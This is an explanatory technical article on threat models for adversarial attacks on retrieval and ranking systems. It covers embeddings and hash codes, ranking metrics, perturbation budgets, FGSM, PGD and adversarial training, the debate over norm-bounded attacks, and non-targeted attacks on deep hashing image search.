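# Threat models for adversarial attacks on retrieval systems: attack goals, success criteria and perturbation budgets

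## How retrieval works and what a threat model specifies

A retrieval system takes a query, compares it with the items in a collection, and returns the items it scores as most relevant, best first. Web search, product search by photograph, face recognition against a database of portraits, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) all work this way. In RAG, a language model answers from documents that a retrieval system has fetched. An adversarial attack on a retrieval system is a deliberate change to the query or the collection that makes the returned list wrong.

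People manipulated search results long before neural networks. In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the practice back to the first years of the web and describe how spammers rework a page's text to make it look relevant to particular queries. Search engines learned to detect that fairly easily. Neural networks brought a different weakness, in that a change a reader or viewer would hardly notice can move an item a long way in the ranking. Researchers judge whether such an attack has worked using a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, which results count as wrong, and how much the attacker is allowed to change.

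### From query to ranked list

The collection that a retrieval system searches is called the corpus, though papers on image search also call it the gallery or database. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size of a corpus at millions or billions of documents, from which the system returns a short list of the best *k*. This list, called the top *k*, matters far more than the lower-ranked results because users rarely look further down.

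Most current systems compare a query with an item using embeddings. A neural network *f* turns the query *q* and each item *c* into vectors, and training pushes the vectors of related things close together. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) use the straight-line distance between the query and item vectors, $d(q,c) = \|f(q) - f(c)\|$. The system sorts the items by this distance, smallest first. An attacker changes the order by altering an image or a text, which shifts its vector.

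Comparing vectors is fast but crude, so large text search systems almost always work in two stages. A retriever scans the whole corpus and picks out some candidates, then a slower and more accurate neural ranking model reorders only those. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) dates the two-stage approach to at least the 1960s. Today the first stage is often a dense retriever, which embeds the query and document separately. The second is often a cross-encoder, which takes both texts as one input and can weigh each word of the query against each word of the document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) puts the usual candidate set at 50 to 1,000 documents and notes that reranking cannot recover a relevant document that the first stage missed.

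A recent example is the search pipeline in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), built for research articles on the amoeba *Dictyostelium*. It runs a dense retriever alongside BM25, a formula that rewards exact word overlap with the query. The pipeline merges their lists, reorders the result with a cross-encoder, and then blends the new order with the earlier one. If an attacker manipulated only the cross-encoder's ranking, the BM25 and dense rankings would still influence the final order.

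The two stages therefore give an attacker two different tasks. In Liu and colleagues' terms, an "adversarial retrieval attack" gets a document into the candidate set when it would otherwise have been left out, and an "adversarial ranking attack" changes the rank of a document already in the set. Success at the second is not evidence of success at the first. An experiment that starts from a ready-made candidate list assumes that the retriever has already selected the attacker's document.

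### Hash codes

Large image collections often replace the embedding with a hash code, a short string of +1 and −1 values. The network computes its usual vector, and the system keeps only the sign of each entry. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) gives the reasons for doing so: the codes take little space, and a computer can compare them very quickly. The comparison uses Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. For codes of length *K*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, write it as

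$$D_H(b_1,b_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(K - b_1^{\top} b_2\right).$$

Each position where the codes agree adds 1 to the product $b_1^{\top} b_2$, and each position where they differ subtracts 1. Two eight-bit codes that agree in five places and differ in three have a product of 5 − 3 = 2, so their distance is (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

Yuan and colleagues test codes of 16 to 64 bits. With 16 bits, only 17 distances are possible, so a large gallery contains many ties. A perturbation that shifts the network's raw output without flipping any signs leaves the ranking unchanged, so an attacker has to flip at least one.

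### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose a system returns eight items, and the three relevant ones, A, B and C, are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Recall at 3 is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top three, which here is two of three, or 0.67. Average precision takes the whole list into account. Precision at a given rank is the share of items down to that rank that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the relevant items. Precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at B and 3/6 at C, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5)/3 = 0.72.

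Suppose an attack pushes B from rank 3 to the bottom. C moves up one place to rank 5, and the three precisions become 1/1, 2/5 and 3/8. Recall at 3 falls by half, and average precision falls to 0.59. A different attack on the original list moves A from rank 1 to rank 3 and keeps the other documents in the same order.

| | Ranks of the relevant items | Recall at 3 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
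| Before any attack | 1, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| B moved from rank 3 to rank 8 | 1, 5, 8 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| A moved from rank 1 to rank 3 | 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

By average precision the second attack did more damage. By recall at 3 it did none at all.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all queries. Stanford NLP's textbook account, *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, counts a relevant item that the system never returns as a precision of 0, so if the first attack had removed B from the list, the score would have been 0.47 instead of 0.59. It also gives every query equal weight, although scores for a single system commonly range from 0.1 on one query to 0.7 on another. A drop measured on a handful of queries may therefore be due as much to the choice of queries as to the attack.

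All of these scores also depend on a rule for what counts as relevant. Text collections usually rely on human judgments. In the image collections that Yuan and colleagues use, two pictures count as similar if they share at least one label. Under that rule, an attack could replace every picture of a dog on a beach in the results with a picture of an empty beach without lowering the mAP for a query labelled "dog" and "beach".

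### The four parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, requires a threat model to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so that a claim of robustness can be falsified. Without these details, the claim "this system resists attack" is either trivially false, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights will always win, or too vague for any experiment to contradict. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, bases its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on much the same elements. For retrieval, it is useful to split capabilities into access, which is the set of inputs the attacker can change, and budget, which is how far the attacker may change them. The threat model then has four parts: goal, knowledge, access and budget.

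The goal describes the list of results the attacker wants. The attacker may only want irrelevant results to come back (a non-targeted attack), or may want results of a chosen kind (a targeted attack, in image search terminology). The attacker may instead want to move one particular item higher or lower in the list.

A threat model specifies how much the attacker knows about the system, which can range from everything to almost nothing. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute directly which small change to the input would move the ranking most. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't see the parameters and learns only from the system's outputs, so the amount they learn depends on what those outputs contain. If the system returns relevance scores, the attacker can try an edit and keep it if the score rises even slightly. If it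 returns only an ordered list, the attacker can't detect an improvement until the item moves above another one. *Led to Mislead* (2026) assumes this ranks-only access, on the grounds that commercial search systems show ordered results without scores.

An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters usually works with a surrogate, a model that the attacker does control. The attacker builds the adversarial example against the surrogate and hopes that it transfers to the real system. In *Order-Disorder* (2022), the attacker sends many queries to the target, collects the ranked lists, and trains an imitation model on them. A ranked list of ten documents provides 45 pairwise comparisons, whereas a classifier that returns only its decision provides a single label. *EMPRA* (2024) points to two drawbacks: imitation requires enough queries to the target, and documents tuned to one surrogate may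 fail against another model. Using a generic ranking model trained on public data as the surrogate avoids the imitation step. *Led to Mislead* queries the target only during a preparation phase, after which its text generator produces adversarial content without further contact with the target.

"Black-box" thus covers different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Order-Disorder* uses the term even when the attacker also holds a small part of the target's training data, while *Led to Mislead* uses it only when the attacker has no knowledge of that data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a finer scale, with a grey-box level in the middle and, at the far end, a no-box level where the attacker has no direct access.

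Attack papers and defence papers also have reason to assume different levels of attacker knowledge. An attack is more alarming if it requires little knowledge of the system, while a defence is more convincing if it withstands a well-informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell defenders to assume an attacker with full knowledge of how the defence works. Robustness against that attacker implies robustness against a less informed one, but testing a defence only against black-box attacks does not show that it withstands white-box ones.

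Access means where the attacker can intervene: the query, an item already in the corpus, or a new item (adding items is known as corpus poisoning). The attacker's circumstances usually determine this. In the product-search example of Zhou and colleagues, a seller can alter the photograph of their own product but not the pictures shoppers upload, whereas someone who intercepts the traffic can alter an uploaded picture without touching the catalogue. An altered query affects only one search, while an altered catalogue photograph competes in every search, and Zhou and colleagues define success for the latter over a whole set of queries. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) recommends separating what an attacker knows from what an attacker can alter. The distinction is useful here because the seller may know nothing about the ranking model and still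 have complete control of the photograph.

The budget limits the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \leq \epsilon$: by some measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$, the altered input $x'$ may lie no further than ε from the original $x$. For images the measure is usually a cap on how much any pixel may change, for text it may be a number of replaced words or a degree of similarity, and for planted documents it is their number. Some definitions contain no hard limit, however. Liu and colleagues give this general form for attacks that promote a text document *d* by adding a perturbation *p*:

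$$\max_{p}\; \left( K - \pi_f(q, d \oplus p) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Sim}(d, d \oplus p) \right)$$

Here $\pi_f$ is the rank that the model *f* assigns to the altered document, Sim measures how similar that document is to the original, and λ is the weight given to similarity relative to rank. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 10, gaining one place in the ranking offsets a 0.1 drop in similarity. The formula sets no minimum similarity, so the attacker can keep trading it for rank. A success rate obtained this way means little unless the paper also reports how similar the documents stayed.

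Changing any of the four parts of a threat model changes what the experiment measures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, therefore concludes that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the defence's threat model too. In their view, an attack that exceeds the budget a defence was designed for has not broken the defence, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

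### Why a classifier's definition of error does not carry over

Researchers first developed these ideas for classifiers, where success is simple to define. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses $C(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to an input $x$ and $y$ for the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the adversarial input $x^{adv}$ gets any wrong label, so that $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds if $C(x^{adv}) = y^{*}$, where $y^{*}$ is the label the attacker chose. Geometrically, the attacker has to move the input across a decision boundary between classes. Whether the attack succeeds does not depend on any other input.

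An item in a ranked list has no boundary of this kind. Its rank is one plus the number of items closer to the query, so it depends on the query and on every competitor. An item at distance 0.50 ranks fourth if three rivals are closer, at 0.45, 0.48 and 0.49. An attacker who reduces its distance to 0.47 moves it up to second. If the three rivals were instead at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the same change would leave it in fourth place. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attacks built for classifiers do not fit ranking models, and restate the attacker's aim as a set of inequalities between distances, one for each rival the item should pass.

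Yuan and colleagues describe a related difficulty in attacking hashing models. A hashing model outputs a code, and the right answer to a query is a whole group of items, so the attacker has no single label to push away from, as they would with a classifier. The attacker must first choose a point in the code space to represent the correct results, and different choices give attacks of different strength.

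"Wrong" therefore needs its own definition, and several are in use. For attacks that promote a document, Liu and colleagues describe the attack success rate as the percentage of target documents that the attack boosts. They also list the average number of places gained and the percentage of target documents that reach the top K. If K is 10, a document that climbs from rank 900 to rank 880 is a success by the first measure, a gain of 20 places by the second, and a failure by the third. An attack can have a success rate of 100% even if no user ever sees any of the documents it boosts.

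Defenders face the same choice of metric. Liu and colleagues call a model δ-robust for a given metric if its scores on the original and altered test data differ by no more than δ, and they leave the value of δ to the application. With δ at 0.1, the eight-item system above is robust to the attack on A under recall at 3 but not under average precision.

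## Why perturbations are kept small (2013–2018)

The budget ε came to retrieval from work on image classifiers, where it began as a measurement and only later became a rule. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an assumption most people would grant: a change too small to see does not turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else, so a good classifier should not change its answer. To test this, they took an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier *f* output *l*:

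$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all *m* pixel values within the valid range. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a large network, so they approximated one. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for label *l* (a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to assigning *l*), and adjusted the weight until the classifier assigned that label.

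This worked on every image they tried, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". Against AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right.

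This experiment has no perturbation budget. The attacker always succeeds eventually, and the result is the size of the change needed. Carlini and colleagues list the average smallest change as one of two standard measures of robustness. The other, which most later work uses, is the worst loss an attacker can cause within a fixed budget ε.

### Three norms

A norm reduces the whole difference between two images, δ = *x′* − *x*, to a single number. Three are common in this literature:

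$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance from the original input, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size, has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, each value may rise or fall by up to 8 levels out of 255. If every value changes by the full 8 levels, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Turning a black square of 7 × 7 pixels white gives nearly the same ℓ2 norm.

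| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A 7 × 7 black square turns white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |

An ℓ2 limit of 12.2 allows both the square and the faint change to the whole picture. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the square, and an ℓ0 limit of 147 rules out the faint change.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without the norm, the scale and the image size. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which some papers write as 8 or 0.031, allows an ℓ2 change of only 1.7 on a 32 × 32 colour image. Averaged over the pixels, 8/255 is almost five times the change that Szegedy and colleagues needed against AlexNet in the first experiments.

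### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such faint changes matter because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the output. With *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, the output shifts by ε*mn*. For the 150,528 values above, with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 47. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.12. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

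Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a network in a single step:

1. Run the image *x* through the network and compute the loss *J* for the true label *y*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
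5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255.

Without the clipping, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as a practical necessity, the formula is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. To aim for a chosen label *t* instead, the attacker computes the loss for *t* and subtracts the signs, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. The sign function ties the attack to the ℓ∞ norm, since every value moves by exactly ε. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, prints the formula without it. Read literally, that version no longer caps the change to a pixel at ε.

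Goodfellow and colleagues chose ε on two different grounds. For photographs, they based it on the precision of the image file. A file with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to one. Their best-known example uses ε = 0.007, which they match to the smallest bit of such a file. For MNIST they used 0.25, far above 1/255. Changes of this size are easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified the value by noting that each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. At that setting, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

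### Projected gradient descent

FGSM follows the slope at the original image and takes one large step, although the slope may change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take its signs, as in FGSM.
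3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. A thorough attacker then restarts from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and *S* for the set of allowed changes,

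$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. The pixel may range from 92 to 108. From a random start at 105, a step up takes it to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back to 106. FGSM, which takes only one step, would have set the pixel to 92 or 108.

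PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment could not exclude rare points with much higher loss that such a search never finds.

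Different attack algorithms can give different results at the same perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. Because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, a robustness figure needs to be reported with both the attack and the budget.

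### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small network, but their attack was too slow to do this at scale. FGSM was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues built it into the training objective:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta,x,y) = \alpha J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\left(\theta,\, x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\, y\right)$$

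Here α is a weight (unrelated to the step size in PGD), and they set it to 0.5, so the clean and altered images count equally. They recompute the altered images as the network changes, so that these stay effective against its current version.

On FGSM examples, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the direction of the adversarial perturbations. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

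Mądry and colleagues dropped the weighted sum and trained against the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The objective has no separate term for clean images, but the worst-case loss can't be lower than the clean loss because δ = 0 is an allowed change. If an image has a clean loss of 0.2 and a worst-case loss of 1.8, the weighted sum with α = 0.5 is 1.0 and the min-max objective is 1.8. Lowering the clean loss by 0.1 while raising the worst-case loss by 0.1 leaves the weighted sum unchanged but raises the min-max objective to 1.9.

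The stronger inner attack mattered a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they trained on, so it may not hold against a stronger attack.

Trained with PGD in the inner loop, the MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 against the strongest attack tested. Accuracy dropped sharply when ε was just above the value used in training. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Defences for image retrieval build on these objectives and inherit the choice of *S*.

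### What a small budget secures

Researchers have had several reasons for keeping perturbations small, and a norm serves some of them much better than others.

One reason to keep perturbations small is that the correct answer should stay the same, so that a changed output is clearly an error. If every image within distance ε of a "7" is still a 7, nobody has to label the altered images by hand. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a way to propagate labels from known points to their neighbours. It works only while ε is small compared with the differences between classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover a digit from that. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a published claim of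 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Someone has to look at the images to find where the safe range ends, because it can't be determined from the norm alone.

Another reason for keeping perturbations small is that people should not notice them. A small enough ε ensures this, but at larger values the norms match human vision poorly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which is a large change in any of these norms for most images but would barely be noticed by viewers. Pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also differ widely in appearance, with some looking almost identical to it and others badly damaged. Whether viewers notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to be suspicious.

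A limit also stops an attacker from winning trivially by replacing the photograph with a different one. But this is only a reason to have some limit, and a rule that the photograph must still show the same object would work just as well.

A norm is most useful for comparing attacks. Any laboratory can compute it, and two attacks with the same ε, norm and data face the same constraint. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for classifiers, depends on this. It also repeats criticisms that an earlier benchmark averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst, tested models under threat models they had not trained for, and allowed excessively large changes. Even with a fixed ε, the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so published figures depend on which attack the researchers ran. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later studies found to be less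 robust than first reported.

### Do real attackers need to be subtle?

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that small perturbations are worth studying as a puzzle about neural networks, but they objected to papers that presented this work as security research. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They then looked for a real system whose attackers face such a restriction, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker has to preserve.

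| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes no person can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras and guards |
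| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Email spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated stream will tolerate visible cropping as long as they can follow the match. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the common example of a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car, and observe that knocking the sign over is easier and requires no machine learning. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on clean images.

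They tested the point on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which no one had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. They changed only background pixels, by large and obvious amounts, which left every digit readable but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error. Both attacks exceed the stated budget, so neither breaks the defence under Carlini and colleagues' rule. But they show that the 89.3% figure is a poor guide to how the network performs against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

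Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019. They agreed that norm limits match real threats poorly and that robustness within them does not imply robustness elsewhere. But they argued that a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, so a small budget is a useful minimum test. *RobustBench* likewise calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the critique and the reply, added a separate note to the critique saying that security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that FGSM errors are.

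The reply is convincing when the attacker controls the file, because someone free to make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one. It is weaker when the attacker works through a camera, which may blur a change of a few brightness levels, or does not know enough about the model to compute the right direction for the change. If an attack succeeds with ε = 8/255, an attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom can succeed as well, but a defence that holds at 8/255 may still fail against a cropped picture. A seller who edits a product photograph to rank higher in a search engine can make larger changes such as cropping, since the photograph only has to keep showing the product.

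NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), takes a middle position by treating small perturbations as typical but not as part of the definition. It defines an adversarial example by the changed output and adds that this "often" takes only a minimal perturbation. Vassilev and colleagues ask that altered text keep its meaning and that altered programs and network traffic still work. The real cases they cite support Gilmer and colleagues. In a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient methods. Work on small norms continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the problem by the distance between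 the original and the altered input.

### Web authors and ranking competitions

Web spammers were practical attackers of this kind. They had no fixed ε, but the need to maintain page quality limited their edits. A page stuffed with search terms may rank higher, but it is of little use to the people who open it, and a spam filter may remove it. In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) distinguish spam from legitimate search engine optimisation, in which the edited page often stays close to the original.

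They also applied the classifier researchers' idea of a small change to ranking. They justified this with the cluster hypothesis, an old principle of information retrieval which holds that closely related documents tend to be relevant to the same queries. If so, a slightly edited page should keep roughly its old score, just as a slightly changed input to a classifier should keep its label.

Like Szegedy and colleagues, they measure robustness as the smallest change that has an effect. Their ranking function *f* scores a vector of features that describes the document and the query together, such as word matches or incoming links. The "pointwise" robustness of a document is the length of the shortest change to this vector that raises its score. The "pairwise" version asks for more, namely the shortest change **v** that lifts a document *d₂* above a rival *d₁*:

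$$\rho_{pair}(f; d_1, d_2, q) = \min_{v} \|v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(d_2 + v) > f(d_1)$$

A simple linear ranking function might multiply two features by the weights 3 and 4 and add the results. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so moving a document one unit in the best direction raises its score by 5. A document with a score of 8 needs a change of just over 0.4 to pass a rival at 10, and just over 0.1 to pass a rival at 8.5. But any change in that direction, however small, raises the document's own score. Pointwise robustness is therefore zero for every linear ranking function, and only the pairwise definition takes rival documents into account.

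Goren and colleagues proved that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, limits how far a given edit can move a linear function's scores. This does not guarantee steadier rankings, because shrinking all the weights equally also shrinks the gaps between documents' scores and leaves their order unchanged. They found more direct evidence in competitions where students edited documents solely to rank as high as possible. Rankings were more stable under stronger regularisation, and RankSVM, a linear method, gave more stable rankings than LambdaMART, a more flexible method based on decision trees.

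Distance between feature vectors is poorly suited as a budget for documents, however. New links to a page can change its features without changing its text, and a rewrite that ruins the text for readers may barely change them. Gilmer and colleagues made the same criticism of malware research, where malware writers have no reason to stay close to the original program in the defender's features. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) extended the concern about "ranking-incentivized" authors to neural models. It compares the ranked lists before and after an attack on the documents, and one of its measures covers only the top-ranked document. Attacks on neural text rankers then limited changes to the text instead of the features, by capping the number of changed words or requiring a similar meaning.

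## Non-targeted attacks on image search (2018–2021)

Yuan and colleagues formally define the non-targeted attack on hashing systems. Given a query *x* with label *y* and a hashing model *F*, the attacker looks for an altered query *x′* that makes *F* retrieve items irrelevant to *x*. The perturbation *x′* − *x* should be as small as possible so that people don't notice it.

This definition sets no ε and doesn't specify how much of the returned list has to be irrelevant. For some attackers, the goal determines how much. *QAIR* (Li, Li et al., 2021) describes a copyright check that searches a database of protected graphic designs and looks for the same design among the closest matches. Someone who submits a stolen design passes the check if the original is not among those few matches, so the rest of the ranking doesn't matter to them. Most researchers had no such attacker in mind and chose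 their own criterion.

### Three objectives for hash codes

*Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented the first attack on deep hashing, hash adversary generation (HAG). HAG maximises the Hamming distance between the hash codes of the altered and original queries, $D_H(F(x'), F(x))$. It requires only the model and the query image, not labels or knowledge of the gallery.

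Lu and colleagues (2021), in *A Smart Adversarial Attack on Deep Hashing Based Image Retrieval*, objected to this focus on a single image. Their attack, SDHA, moves the query's code away from the codes of the relevant images, using weights designed around average precision.

Yuan and colleagues also bring in the irrelevant images. Their attack, which shares the name SAAT with the training method they built on it, first computes one "mainstay code" $b_m$ to represent the correct results:

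$$b_m = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\, b_i^{(p)} - \sum_j w_j\, b_j^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $b_i^{(p)}$ are the codes of relevant images and $b_j^{(n)}$ those of irrelevant ones. At each position, the formula adds the weighted bits of the relevant images, subtracts those of the irrelevant images, and takes the sign of the result. Yuan and colleagues prove that this code minimizes the weighted Hamming distance to the relevant images minus the weighted distance to the irrelevant ones. The proof is short because Hamming distance is a sum over positions, so each bit can take its best value independently. A relevant image gets a larger weight if it shares more labels with the query, and dividing by the size of each group keeps the irrelevant images from dominating just because there are more of them.

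A small example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the query's code is ++++++++ and the gallery has three relevant images (A, B and C) and three irrelevant ones (D, E and F). One attack flips bits 1 to 3 of the code and another flips bits 4 to 6.

| Image | Code | Distance before | After flipping bits 1–3 | After flipping bits 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (relevant) | −+++++++ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
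| B (relevant) | −−++++++ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C (relevant) | +−−+++++ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| D | +++−−−−+ | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| E | ++++−−−− | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| F | +++−−−−− | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Both attacks move the query's code by three bits, so they score the same under HAG's objective. The first leaves A, B and C as the top three results and average precision at 1. The second changes the top three to D, F and E and lowers average precision to 0.38. Both attacks succeed if success is measured by distance moved, but only the second succeeds if the attack must change which images are returned.

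The other two objectives distinguish between these attacks. An unweighted version of SDHA would maximise the average distance to the relevant codes, which falls from 1.67 to 1.33 under the first attack and rises to 4.67 under the second. For SAAT with equal weights, the mainstay code is −−−+++++. The first attack reduces the distance to this code from 3 to 0, whereas the second raises it to 6.

HAG does better when it can flip more bits. If it flips all eight, every distance *d* becomes 8 − *d* and the ranking reverses, but this also brings to the top any relevant image that the model had wrongly ranked last. SDHA has a different weakness. If every image in the gallery has a + at some position, flipping that bit moves the query away from the relevant images but changes no ranks, because every distance grows by one. In SAAT's vote, the relevant and irrelevant images cancel out at that position.

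### Making the codes differentiable

With the mainstay code fixed, the SAAT attack is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} D_H(F(x'), b_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

Projected gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the sign function that produces the code has none. It is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Yuan and colleagues therefore replace it with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve from −1 to +1. Since the Hamming distance grows as the product of the two codes shrinks, the attacker can maximise

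$$-\frac{1}{K}\, b_m^{\top} \tanh(\alpha f_\theta(x')),$$

where $f_\theta(x')$ is the network's output before the signs are taken and α (unrelated to the α of the previous section) controls how closely the curve resembles the sign function.

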